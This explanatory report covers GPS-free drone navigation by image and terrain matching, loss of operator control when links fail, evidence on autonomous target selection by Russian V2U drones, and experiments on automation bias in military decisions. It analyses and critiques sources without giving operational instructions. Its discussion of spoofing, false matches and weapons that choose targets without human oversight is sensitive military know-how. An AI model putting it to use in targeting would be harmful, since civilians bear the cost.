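Visual navigation means estimating position or movement from camera images. The simpler form tracks movement from frame to frame. Software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a roof, finds them again in the next frame and uses the shift to calculate how far the drone has moved. This requires no map, but the calculation requires the drone's height above the ground, because the same shift in the picture means a longer distance when the drone is higher. If the height is wrong by 10 per cent, so is the distance. Errors still accumulate, though more slowly than inertial ones. A drone that misjudges distance by 1 per cent is one kilometre off after flying 100.

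To remove the accumulated error, a drone needs a fix, a fresh measurement of its position. It can get one by matching the view below with satellite images of the route, which staff load before the flight. In the air, software adjusts the camera picture to the scale and direction of the stored images, scores how closely it resembles one place after another, and takes the best match as the drone's estimated position. Ukraine's Defence Ministry describes drones that do this with roads, rivers and the contours of the land, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*.

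Locating the drone on a map gets harder the further it has drifted. If its position is uncertain by 18 metres, the software has only a small patch of map to search. At 1.8 kilometres, the patch is 10,000 times larger and probably contains several places that look alike. Frequent fixes therefore keep the search area small and make a false match less likely.

American engineers developed two forms of matching for cruise missiles in the 1970s. Terrain Contour Matching, or TERCOM, measures the rise and fall of the ground with a radar altimeter and looks for the same profile in a stored map of heights. The Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator, or DSMAC, compares pictures. The Belfer Center dates their fielding to 1983 and 1986, and considers today's image matching fundamentally the same algorithm run on ordinary computers. The biggest changes have been in the cost and the supply of maps. Fakti.bg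 reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, says even Google's pictures are good enough for basic orientation.

### Combining the estimates

A drone may have several estimates of its position at once, and they will not agree. The usual way to combine them is a calculation known as a Kalman filter, which predicts the position from the motion sensors and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. It gives more weight to whichever estimate has the smaller expected error. For two independent estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂, with expected errors *s*₁ and *s*₂,

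combined position = (*x*₁/*s*₁² + *x*₂/*s*₂²) / (1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²)

Suppose the expected error is 200 metres for the inertial estimate and 20 metres for the map match. The match gets 100 times the weight, so if the two positions are 150 metres apart, the combined position is about 1.5 metres from the match.

This works well as long as the expected errors are realistic. If the software has matched the wrong street but still assumes an error of 20 metres, the combined position moves to the wrong street. Designers guard against this by having the software reject any fix that is too far from its prediction. But after a long time without a fix, the prediction is less certain, so the limit has to be looser and more false matches pass. The same test is better at catching spoofing that makes the position jump than spoofing that shifts it gradually.

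A simpler arrangement uses one method at a time and moves to the next when the first fails. The Belfer Center's paper illustrates this with a computer simulation of a 25-kilometre flight across an atoll in the South China Sea under complete cloud cover. The simulated drone tried to get a fix at each of 44 checkpoints. Image matching provided none, terrain height provided 31 and magnetic measurements provided 10. At the other three, the drone had only its inertial sensors. The median error was 21 metres. The simulation shows how the switching works but is not evidence of accuracy. According to the paper, it was not a flight test and the accuracy figures are targets. Terrain matching also did surprisingly well for an atoll, since the paper notes that the method performs poorly over flat ground.

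### Where matching fails

Matching works only if the drone has a view of the ground, the ground has enough detail, and the stored picture still resembles it. Cloud and fog block the view, and darkness removes most of the contrast. Infrared cameras help, but a road that is paler than its surroundings by day may look quite different in infrared at night. Makers are working on this. DroneXL's *Vermeer Bets American Strike Drones Are Useless Without a GPS Replacement* (2026) mentions a Ukrainian company, FirePoint, that matches terrain with a cheap night camera.

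Snow hides the edges of roads and fields, and open water has no fixed features to match. *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) relays a Russian account of how planners allow for such problems with Susanin, the image-matching system in newer Russian strike drones. Over cities, Susanin uses straight lines and sharp contrasts, and over plains it uses roads, power lines and riverbeds. In hills, where shadows make landmarks harder to read, it is mainly a backup. Planners treat water, steppe and desert as dead zones and schedule corrections only at their edges, if at all. Between corrections, the drone flies on its inertial sensors and its position error grows again.

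A landscape can also change after the satellite has photographed it. Kryzhanivska lists new buildings, floods and felled forests, and war adds craters and ruins, especially where armies want to fly. UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* notes that accuracy also varies with the season and the length of shadows, so a picture taken on a June morning may not match well with the same village on a December afternoon.

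Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. Under thick cloud the software finds no match, and an operator who still has a radio link can see that no fix has arrived. Over a housing estate with identical streets, the software may find a good match in the wrong place. As with spoofing, the operator then sees a precise position on the screen and gets no warning that it is wrong. The manufacturers' frequent claim that nobody can jam or spoof a camera is true of radio interference, but the software can still report the wrong position.

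### How good are the current systems?

Most published accuracy figures come from the companies that sell the systems. One seller, the American company Vermeer, makes a system that matches camera images with a three-dimensional map and uses inertial navigation between matches. DroneXL (2026), citing an article in the New York Times Magazine, reports that by the summer of 2025 Vermeer's technicians were fitting the system to Ukrainian drones that struck targets inside Russia. Vermeer's founder, Brian Streem, says the system is in 40 to 50 drones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Use Vermeer Optical Navigation System*.

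The results those drones have achieved are less clear. Fakti.bg's *Technological revolution in drone warfare!*, which draws on the same magazine article, says that the company gave no specific examples, though Streem and an associate said they had confirmed several hits. DroneXL is sympathetic to the technology but points out that the firms vouching for it are customers, not independent evaluators. There is good reason to think Ukraine uses the system in combat, but little basis for saying how accurate it is.

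The Ukrainian company Twist Robotics makes the boldest claim, that its OSCAR system is accurate to roughly 20 metres by day and night, even in fog. NextGen Defense relays the claim, along with the company's figure of more than 500,000 kilometres of testing and operational data. If the claim is true, OSCAR has largely overcome the conditions that defeat other systems. But the total doesn't show how many of those kilometres the drones flew in fog, or how large their errors were there.

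The European company Delian Alliance Industries says OSIRIS has completed over 3,000 kilometres of test flights in Ukraine, including dozens of autonomous flights of more than 50 kilometres, at heights between 70 and 2,000 metres. The average error was under 20 metres compared with civilian GPS, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tests Tomahawk Style Drone Navigation Module Across 3000 Kilometers* (2026). Ukrainian soldiers gave feedback on the trials, which provides some outside scrutiny but not an independent measurement. The company could measure the error only where GPS was working, so the figure probably comes from easier conditions than those the product is designed for.

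An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Theseus, another maker, reported a flight of 564 kilometres over Florida in March 2026 with a median horizontal error of about 52 metres. Half of the errors were larger, and the company did not publish the largest. Chip.pl's *GPS przestaje być niepodwazalną świętością* (2026), a Polish article, points this out and adds that the company has published nothing about night flights, bad weather or monotonous terrain, and that nobody has independently validated the result. In a press release, UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía (2026) claims errors of about 30 metres for its own system whatever the distance, but does specify that this applies only "under favorable operational conditions".

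The best evidence about Susanin, a Russian navigation system, comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which examined a Geran-5 K5-K after it landed almost intact in a field. The Geran-5 is a jet-powered drone that amounts to a small cruise missile. The examiners found a Susanin unit, which they had already identified in the Geran-4, according to UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 are manufactured*. Russian accounts agree on what the system does, so its existence and basic method are fairly certain. Есина (2026), in *БПЛА "Герань" получила систему навигации "Сусанин"*, an article in a Russian government newspaper, cites military channels and compares Susanin with the matching system of the Kh-101 cruise missile.

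Accounts of the method's accuracy differ. Kryzhanivska reports Russian claims that it is accurate to within a few metres at the end of the flight. UNN relays a Ukrainian report that describes it as less accurate than satellite navigation and essentially a backup. Each side may have its own reasons for its account, and examining a drone on the ground can show what equipment it carries but not how accurately it flies.

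Susanin suits fixed targets whose coordinates planners entered before launch, but it cannot find a vehicle that has moved, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster ТСН's *Дрони навчились обходити українську РЕБ*. Beskrestnov says that Russia already uses similar navigation on smaller drones, including the Lancet and the V2U, and he expects rapid development in 2027.

### How a navigation error becomes an intelligence error

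An error in a drone's own position carries over into the coordinates of whatever it films, and other errors add to it. Suppose the position is off by 52 metres, the median in the Florida flight, and a one-degree error in the camera's angle adds about another 52 metres at a distance of three kilometres. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total is usually estimated as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(52² + 52²), or about 74 metres. If the camera looks down at an angle of 30 degrees and the map's ground height is wrong by 20 metres, the point shifts by a further 35 metres and the estimated total rises to about 81. An error of that size may not matter in open country, but in a town it could place the point on the next street.

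The stored satellite images can also be misaligned. If they are off by 15 metres, every position the drone derives from them will be too. A weapon that navigates by the same images may still hit the right building because it shares the error, but one that steers to those coordinates by satellite signals may miss.

The Belfer Center warns that a long-endurance surveillance drone without reliable fixes can place its images only within an area too large to be of operational use. An analyst might then have a sharp picture of a correctly identified truck but not know which of several villages it is in. This is fairly safe if the display shows the margin of error. With spoofing or a false match, the margin looks small, so the analyst has no obvious reason to doubt the location. The wrong position can also cause the software that matches reports to show one truck as two or link it to somebody else's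 radio.

An analyst can sometimes catch a false position by comparing the background of the picture with the map. The error shifts everything in the picture by about the same amount, so three trucks beside a barn still look coherent because the distances between them are right. But the map may show no barn at those coordinates, or it may show a lake. The analyst needs the original picture as well as the mark on the map, and enough time to compare them.

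## What does the operator still control when the radio link is lost?

Once the link is lost, the operator usually cannot steer the drone or call it off. Any remaining control comes from choices people made earlier. They may have chosen a specific vehicle on a screen, or only a type of vehicle somewhere in a district.

Jamming breaks many links in Ukraine, but drones also lose contact because of how they fly. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes interrupt the connection, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He spoke to Business Insider for an August 2026 report, relayed by Dnes.bg. Ordinary radio links tend to fail near the ground, according to Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, quoted by UNITED24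 Media. Operators therefore often lose the picture at the end of an attack, when the camera is close enough to show the target in detail.

### What the person decided, and when

A person keeps the most control when the drone flies a planned route to fixed coordinates. Planners chose the place before launch, perhaps hours earlier, and the software only has to find it. If the drone is armed, they cannot call off the attack after the link fails, which matters more for a building whose occupants come and go than for a fuel tank.

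With target lock, the operator marks one object in the video and the drone completes the approach by itself. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, compares this to a pilot handing over to an aircraft's autopilot for the final few hundred metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the operator's decision is still recent when the drone reaches the target, but the operator can't reverse it without a link.

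Some pilots hand over control earlier. Pavlov and Hunder (2025) quote a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, in the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. His guidance system has cars, motorcycles and other objects stored in its memory, and he says that if he sets his mark two or three kilometres from a car, the system will adjust to the car. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 72 to 108 seconds to cover that distance. The software also does a little of the choosing, because if two cars are near the mark, it has to select one.

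When a drone searches an area for a target, the software alone chooses which object to attack. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where it searches on its own. The operator has chosen the area and the type of object, such as a tank, but can't cancel the search once contact is lost. Nobody has chosen the particular object the drone attacks, which may be a tank that arrived later or a tractor that the software mistakes for a tank. This makes the drone an autonomous weapon. The expert warns that a system error on a 200-kilometre flight could make such a drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

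People have the least control when the software also chooses among the objects it finds. In that case, they have set only the types of object and perhaps an order of priority, possibly during development, months before the attack. Without a link, they cannot object to the drone's choice or even learn of it. According to prm.ua, Beskrestnov distinguishes between recognising a target, selecting it and steering towards it. He says cameras can already recognise objects and keep them in focus, but he describes ranking targets and deciding to attack them as the "immediate future".

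A drone can be designed to abort its attack if it loses contact. The Latvian company Origin Robotics makes an interceptor called Blaze that finds and follows its target automatically but destroys itself if the link breaks, Dnes.bg reports. The person who confirmed the attack can therefore count on a lost link to cancel it. Most strike drones in Ukraine would be of little use with such a rule, because a Russian jammer could stop an attack by cutting the link.

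An operator also needs the link to stay "on the loop", because without it they can neither watch the drone nor stop it. Irina Terekh, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control.

### Target lock and its failures

Once the operator has marked an object, the software stores its appearance, searches for the object in each new picture and steers the drone towards it. Basic versions follow a patch of contrast and need no training on examples, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. More advanced ones can distinguish types of object, which helps them keep tracking a vehicle in cluttered surroundings.

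The Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone, has the basic kind of tracking software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the software follows a moving object that stands out from the background but does not classify the object. If the operator marked a school bus, it would follow that just as it would a troop carrier. The operator therefore has to identify the target before the link fails.

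A lock can fail because the software loses the object, for example when a truck passes under trees or into smoke. Depending on its design, the drone may then fly on towards the truck's last detected position, break off the attack, or search again. UNN describes automatic reacquisition of a lost target as one of the main uses of computer vision when jamming interrupts control. Reacquisition is useful, but if a different truck comes out of the smoke first, the drone may attack a vehicle that nobody chose.

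The software can also switch to another object while the original one is still in view. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The mistake probably saved the vehicle's crew, but on a crowded road it could kill people in a nearby car.

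The situation may also change after the operator has chosen a target. An armoured vehicle may stop beside a bus queue, or its crew may climb out with their hands up. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that AI in drones compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. Better tracking won't help, because the software is still following the object the operator marked.

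### The evidence from Ukraine

Russia first used machine vision on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated similar drones in March 2024, but both sides had difficulty with the technology. In the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone maker blamed weak guidance algorithms for slow progress, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot affect the cable, so the operator keeps the video feed and the controls until impact, but its weight reduces the drone's payload and endurance.

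In March 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. Software handled parts of the task, such as recognising targets or flying the last stretch, while people decided whether to attack and could override the software. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Even an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, which used dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, depended on people steering the machines remotely.

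The same paper gives the best-known hit rates, 10 to 20 per cent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation, and calls this a three- to fourfold improvement. That fits a rise from 20 to 80 per cent, but a rise from 10 to 70 per cent would be sevenfold. The paper also says that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, which is roughly what these rates imply. But it draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, and isn't an independent measurement. It notes that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius", not on a specific point. A rate defined this way doesn't show how often a drone hit the object its operator had marked.

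By early June 2025 neither side was using such drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing. He said it worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but small quadcopters had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. CSIS had reported recognition at an average of one kilometre in combat. The two accounts may refer to different cameras, but the manufacturer's deserves some weight because he has little reason to understate what his own technology can do.

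That same month, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb. Ukraine said that it had smuggled the drones close to the bases in trucks and hit 41 aircraft. It also said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and activated their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. If this is accurate, those drones had to recognise aircraft as well as follow a route. Parked aircraft are an unusually easy case because they are large, distinctive and stationary, and few civilians stand next to them. Dnes.bg, which relays Ukraine's account, does not report how many drones lost contact or how many of those hit anything.

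Target lock became much more common in the following months. In October Beskrestnov said it was "no longer news" on small drones that pilots fly by video, and that Russia was now fitting it to fixed-wing Molniyas. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet, and says all mass-produced Molniyas have basic AI functions. In November Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of which were installed in thousands of drones. Mex told them he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance. People in the industry still said the software often needed improvement.

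Kostiuk and colleagues found that front-line personnel in early 2026 were cautious about a more ambitious system, the swarm, in which drones coordinate with one another. Reliable communication was difficult, the drones cost more, and conditions changed too quickly for the software. Units using one Ukrainian company's swarm software typically flew three to eight drones at a time, and people kept control over lethal decisions.

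In June 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced that a company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor drone's work. A person still chose the target, which was another drone, and ordered the attack. In August Zhluktenko said that many Ukrainian drones had target lock. Dnes.bg reports that people still largely choose the targets.

None of these accounts gives an independently measured hit rate. Judging target lock as a form of control would require knowing how many attacks continued after the link failed, and how many of those hit the marked object, something else or nothing. Launch figures and pilots' stories show that the technology is widely used and sometimes works.

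Armies are also still looking for ways to keep the link. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has put mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others, into long-range drones that attack Kyiv. These drones carry cameras that show the city as they approach.

### The V2U

The most serious claim about autonomy in this war is that the V2U, a small Russian drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms, is probably a fully autonomous weapon. CSIS reaches this conclusion in its paper on Russia, based on missing communication parts, an onboard computer powerful enough to recognise targets, and the way the drones behaved. It also concludes that Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

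Beskrestnov began reporting on the V2U in May 2025, when he estimated 30 to 50 flights a day. On 24 May he described an attack on the village of Velykyi Burluk. Seven V2Us circled overhead, then reportedly dived at cars and people in the market. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* calls this an attempted strike. CSIS, apparently describing the same incident, says that seven drones left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians and chose on their own to attack.

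The dates weaken this reading. Ukrainian military intelligence examined captured V2Us and reported in June that they could search for and select targets. But it also found a mobile-network modem, through which an operator could fly the drone by video, according to RBC-Ukraine. CSIS itself says that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, and that only those from October and November didn't. The attack on the market came months before those later drones, so a person may have chosen the target. A modem doesn't prove that anyone was using it, and witnesses on the ground can only see drones circling and diving, not what mission the planners loaded or whether somebody was watching the video.

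The later drones are better evidence. Beskrestnov said that at least three had no modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. All three are unlikely to have lost their modems in crashes, and he knew where earlier versions had carried them. If the drones had no other receiver, nobody could have controlled them in flight. That doesn't prove that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a link can fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

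The computer makes it more plausible that the drone selects targets, but software that only compares the ground with a map would also need a computer. CSIS says that the V2U reportedly runs a trained recognition network, which is stronger evidence. According to CSIS, the network recognises vehicles and human activity by contrast, shape and motion rather than by "semantic classification", so it is unclear whether the drone could tell a tank from a delivery van.

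Accounts of the intended targets also differ. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes a drone that looks for tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. If so, the attack on the market was either a bad recognition error or an operator's decision. The developers may also have included ordinary cars among the targets, since both armies use them near the front. In June 2025, Calibre Defence found the autonomous targeting difficult to assess because nobody outside the programme knew what the drones were trained to attack.

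A drone's behaviour is easy to misread. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a fast sea drone told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path suggested a person was steering it, although the manufacturer's claims pointed to automatic guidance. CSIS also says that the coloured markings on the V2U's wings may help the drones recognise one another, but that this cannot be confirmed.

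Much of the public evidence also comes from Beskrestnov and Ukrainian military intelligence, so agreement between articles is weaker evidence than it seems. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons that kill civilians, though it also has the wreckage to examine. As late as February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues wrote that people kept control of lethal decisions in this war, but they were describing general practice and did not examine the V2U.

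Russia very likely flew some V2Us without any operator in late 2025, and at least some of these probably selected their own targets. The claim that software chose the people in the market is much weaker. The list of objects in the recognition software and the mission files would help settle both questions.

A similar inference has since appeared about the Molniya drone. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that one hit a Ukrainian facility in 2026 with only a camera and a computer inside and no visible control antenna. The evidence that the drone selected its own target is weaker here, because a facility doesn't move and the planners could have entered its position beforehand.

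### Does finishing the attack preserve human control?

Ukraine's position is that a human, not AI, must make any decision to strike. Target lock can meet this requirement because the operator sees and chooses a particular vehicle, and the software carries out that choice. Armies have long accepted weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells. A drone that loses its signal without a lock could also crash into a house. If the lock makes the drone more likely to hit the vehicle its operator chose, it makes the operator's decision more effective, and fewer drones need to fly.

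The objection is that people should be able to correct a decision to attack for as long as possible. An operator with a working link can turn the drone away if a child runs into the road. After the link fails, the drone's camera may still show the child, but nobody is looking at the picture. A shell can't be called back either, but the person firing it knows that from the start, whereas a drone operator may mark a target expecting to be able to cancel the attack.

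The strength of this objection depends on the time and place. For a tank in an empty field, 11 seconds without supervision is not very different from the flight of a shell. For a car in a town, 108 seconds is long enough for the car to stop outside a school and for the passengers to change. What the drone does if it loses the object also matters. If it abandons the attack, the operator's choice still limits the attack to one vehicle, but if it looks for a similar vehicle, the operator has not chosen the one it finds.

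Jamming can also affect the operator's original choice of target. An operator who expects to lose the link has a reason to mark the target early, from so far away that a tank and a tractor may both look like a few dark dots on the screen.

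## Do people defer to the machine in experiments?

In experiments on military tasks, people have followed a machine's advice too readily, resisted it too much, and ignored it altogether. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Participants were most likely to defer to the machine when they could no longer look at the evidence. None of the experiments resembles the work of somebody who approves a machine's suggestions every day for weeks.

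### The flight simulator

The first evidence for automation bias came from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who monitored a simulated flight unaided with people who also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but the people who had it did worse at monitoring than those who didn't. They made errors of omission, missing events when the computer gave no prompt, and errors of commission, following its recommendations when the instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them.

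These participants had all the information they needed to catch the computer's mistakes. An analyst with the original video on the next screen is in much the same position, but the video helps only if the analyst looks at it.

### When is it a mistake to give way?

Someone who changes an answer because a machine disagrees is not necessarily biased. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the person is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

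chance that it is the machine = *m*(1 − *p*) / (*m*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *m*))

A person should defer to a machine whenever it is right more often than they are. If the person is right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, the machine will be right in about 79 per cent of their disagreements. If the machine is right only half the time, it will be right in 30 per cent of them, and the person should keep their own answer. Participants in experiments seldom know either accuracy rate, so whether they defer depends on what they assume about the machine and themselves.

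### Identifying aircraft

The largest of the military experiments is reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024). In it, 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They learned to recognise an aircraft by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or entirely hidden.

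In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate depended on how much participants knew about AI and how much they had used it. It was 20 per cent among people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent among those near the average, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it, though here the people who knew a little were typical participants.

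These rates count every change of answer, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to take a machine's advice and only indirectly over-trust. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with about 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are nearly guessing lose little by taking advice, and many participants probably realised they were nearly guessing, since they had just seen their practice results. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

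Another result in the same paper is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI made changes on an algorithm's advice that were improvements about half the time. For those with more background, the share was nearly 70 per cent. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people judge when to defer, which matters more than how often they defer.

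### The West Point cadets

To test whether future officers would do better, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Their main results use only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

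The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the counted trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent and the civilians in 45.1 per cent. These are percentages of all counted trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. The cadets' 3.9 per cent is 20 trials out of 516. If the advice was wrong in about half of those trials, as the random design implies, the cadets followed it in 20 of about 258, or nearly 8 per cent.

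The paper uses a statistical model to estimate how often each group would follow wrong advice. The model covers only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the groups is fairly secure.

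The figures for rejected advice are probably less dramatic than they look. The paper says it kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about four-ninths of the rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 524 easier trials with advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right.

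A cadet who already agreed with correct advice had nothing to change, yet the paper's measure would apparently record a rejection. The cadets were right 77 per cent of the time during practice. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, most of the "rejections" were in fact agreement. Kahn and colleagues warn that the measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. Their conclusion that aversion was much more common than bias in both groups is therefore a good deal weaker than their finding about wrong advice.

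It is also uncertain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' training in military decisions and in AI, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task from the start. The civilians got only 52 per cent right during practice, though a difference remains after the model adjusts for this. All of the cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they received a tiny amount of course credit.

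The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the other sample. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, since recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. Their argument is convincing for recognising the shape, but less so for deciding whether to trust the advice. By 2025 many more people had used chatbots and seen them make confident mistakes, which may have changed what they expected of an algorithm.

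The civilians had more confidence in AI's accuracy than the cadets did. Among the civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. People who believe the machine is more accurate have a good reason to defer to it, but in the statistical model, a person's general attitude to AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

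The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, in 8.5 per cent of cases compared with 4.6 per cent when they did not. The description made almost no difference to the civilians, who changed their answers in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of cases. A good supervisor should respond to evidence of testing, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so believing it did not help the cadets.

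### When people cannot look again

Participants deferred far more often in an experiment that removed the evidence before they received advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight images in quick succession, each for 650 milliseconds. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

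The robot introduced itself as fallible. In fact its recommendations were random, which the participants did not know. The first experiment had 135 participants, from a university, and the second had 423, who took part online:

| When the robot disagreed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants reversed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Participants reversed the implied decision on firing | 61.9% | 66.7% |
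| Accuracy before the advice, across all trials | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants in the first experiment had been right 72 per cent of the time on their own. Since the robot disagreed at random, it would have been right in only about 28 per cent of the disagreements, so most people would have done better to ignore it.

The participants did not know this, however, and many thought the robot was better at the task than they were. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Reversing an answer is reasonable for someone who believes that, but they were wrong to believe it, because they had no evidence that the robot was good at anything. They could not find out during the 12 trials, because they never learned whether an answer was right.

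The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second experiment, participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when an expressive humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. The text box is much closer than the humanoid to what an analyst sees on a targeting screen.

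Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to reproduce military targeting. It tested memory of a brief image, whereas an analyst can usually replay a video. It also had no human adviser for comparison, and people who are unsure of their memory may well defer to a confident colleague just as often. The results therefore show that people trusted an unreliable adviser, but not that they did so because it was a machine.

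### When people can see the target for themselves

An Australian experiment went almost to the other extreme. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger carried either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. They could shoot by clicking the mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

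Some clips had labels like those that recognition software puts on objects, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. The trainees apparently relied on what they could see in the video.

This did not always help them. In one series of clips, trainees decided correctly much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so they tended to shoot people they should have spared. A correct label for the camera might have prevented some of these mistakes, but the experiment showed no sign that it did.

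With 81 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. On the scale of the statistical model, the change from rifle to camera had an effect of −1.72. The standard errors for the labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.43, and an estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of the labels a quarter as large as that of the camera in its most precise part, and one half as large in its least precise part. The result shows that the labels did not dominate the decision, but they may still have influenced it.

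Dobos and colleagues suggest that they may have got this result because they had told the trainees in a briefing that labels could be wrong. That may have contributed, but people in the American experiment followed the robot even though it also said it was fallible. The more important difference is probably that the trainees were still looking at the stranger when they decided.

### When a strike may kill civilians

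The two experiments that come closest to real targeting software found distrust of the machine. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property.

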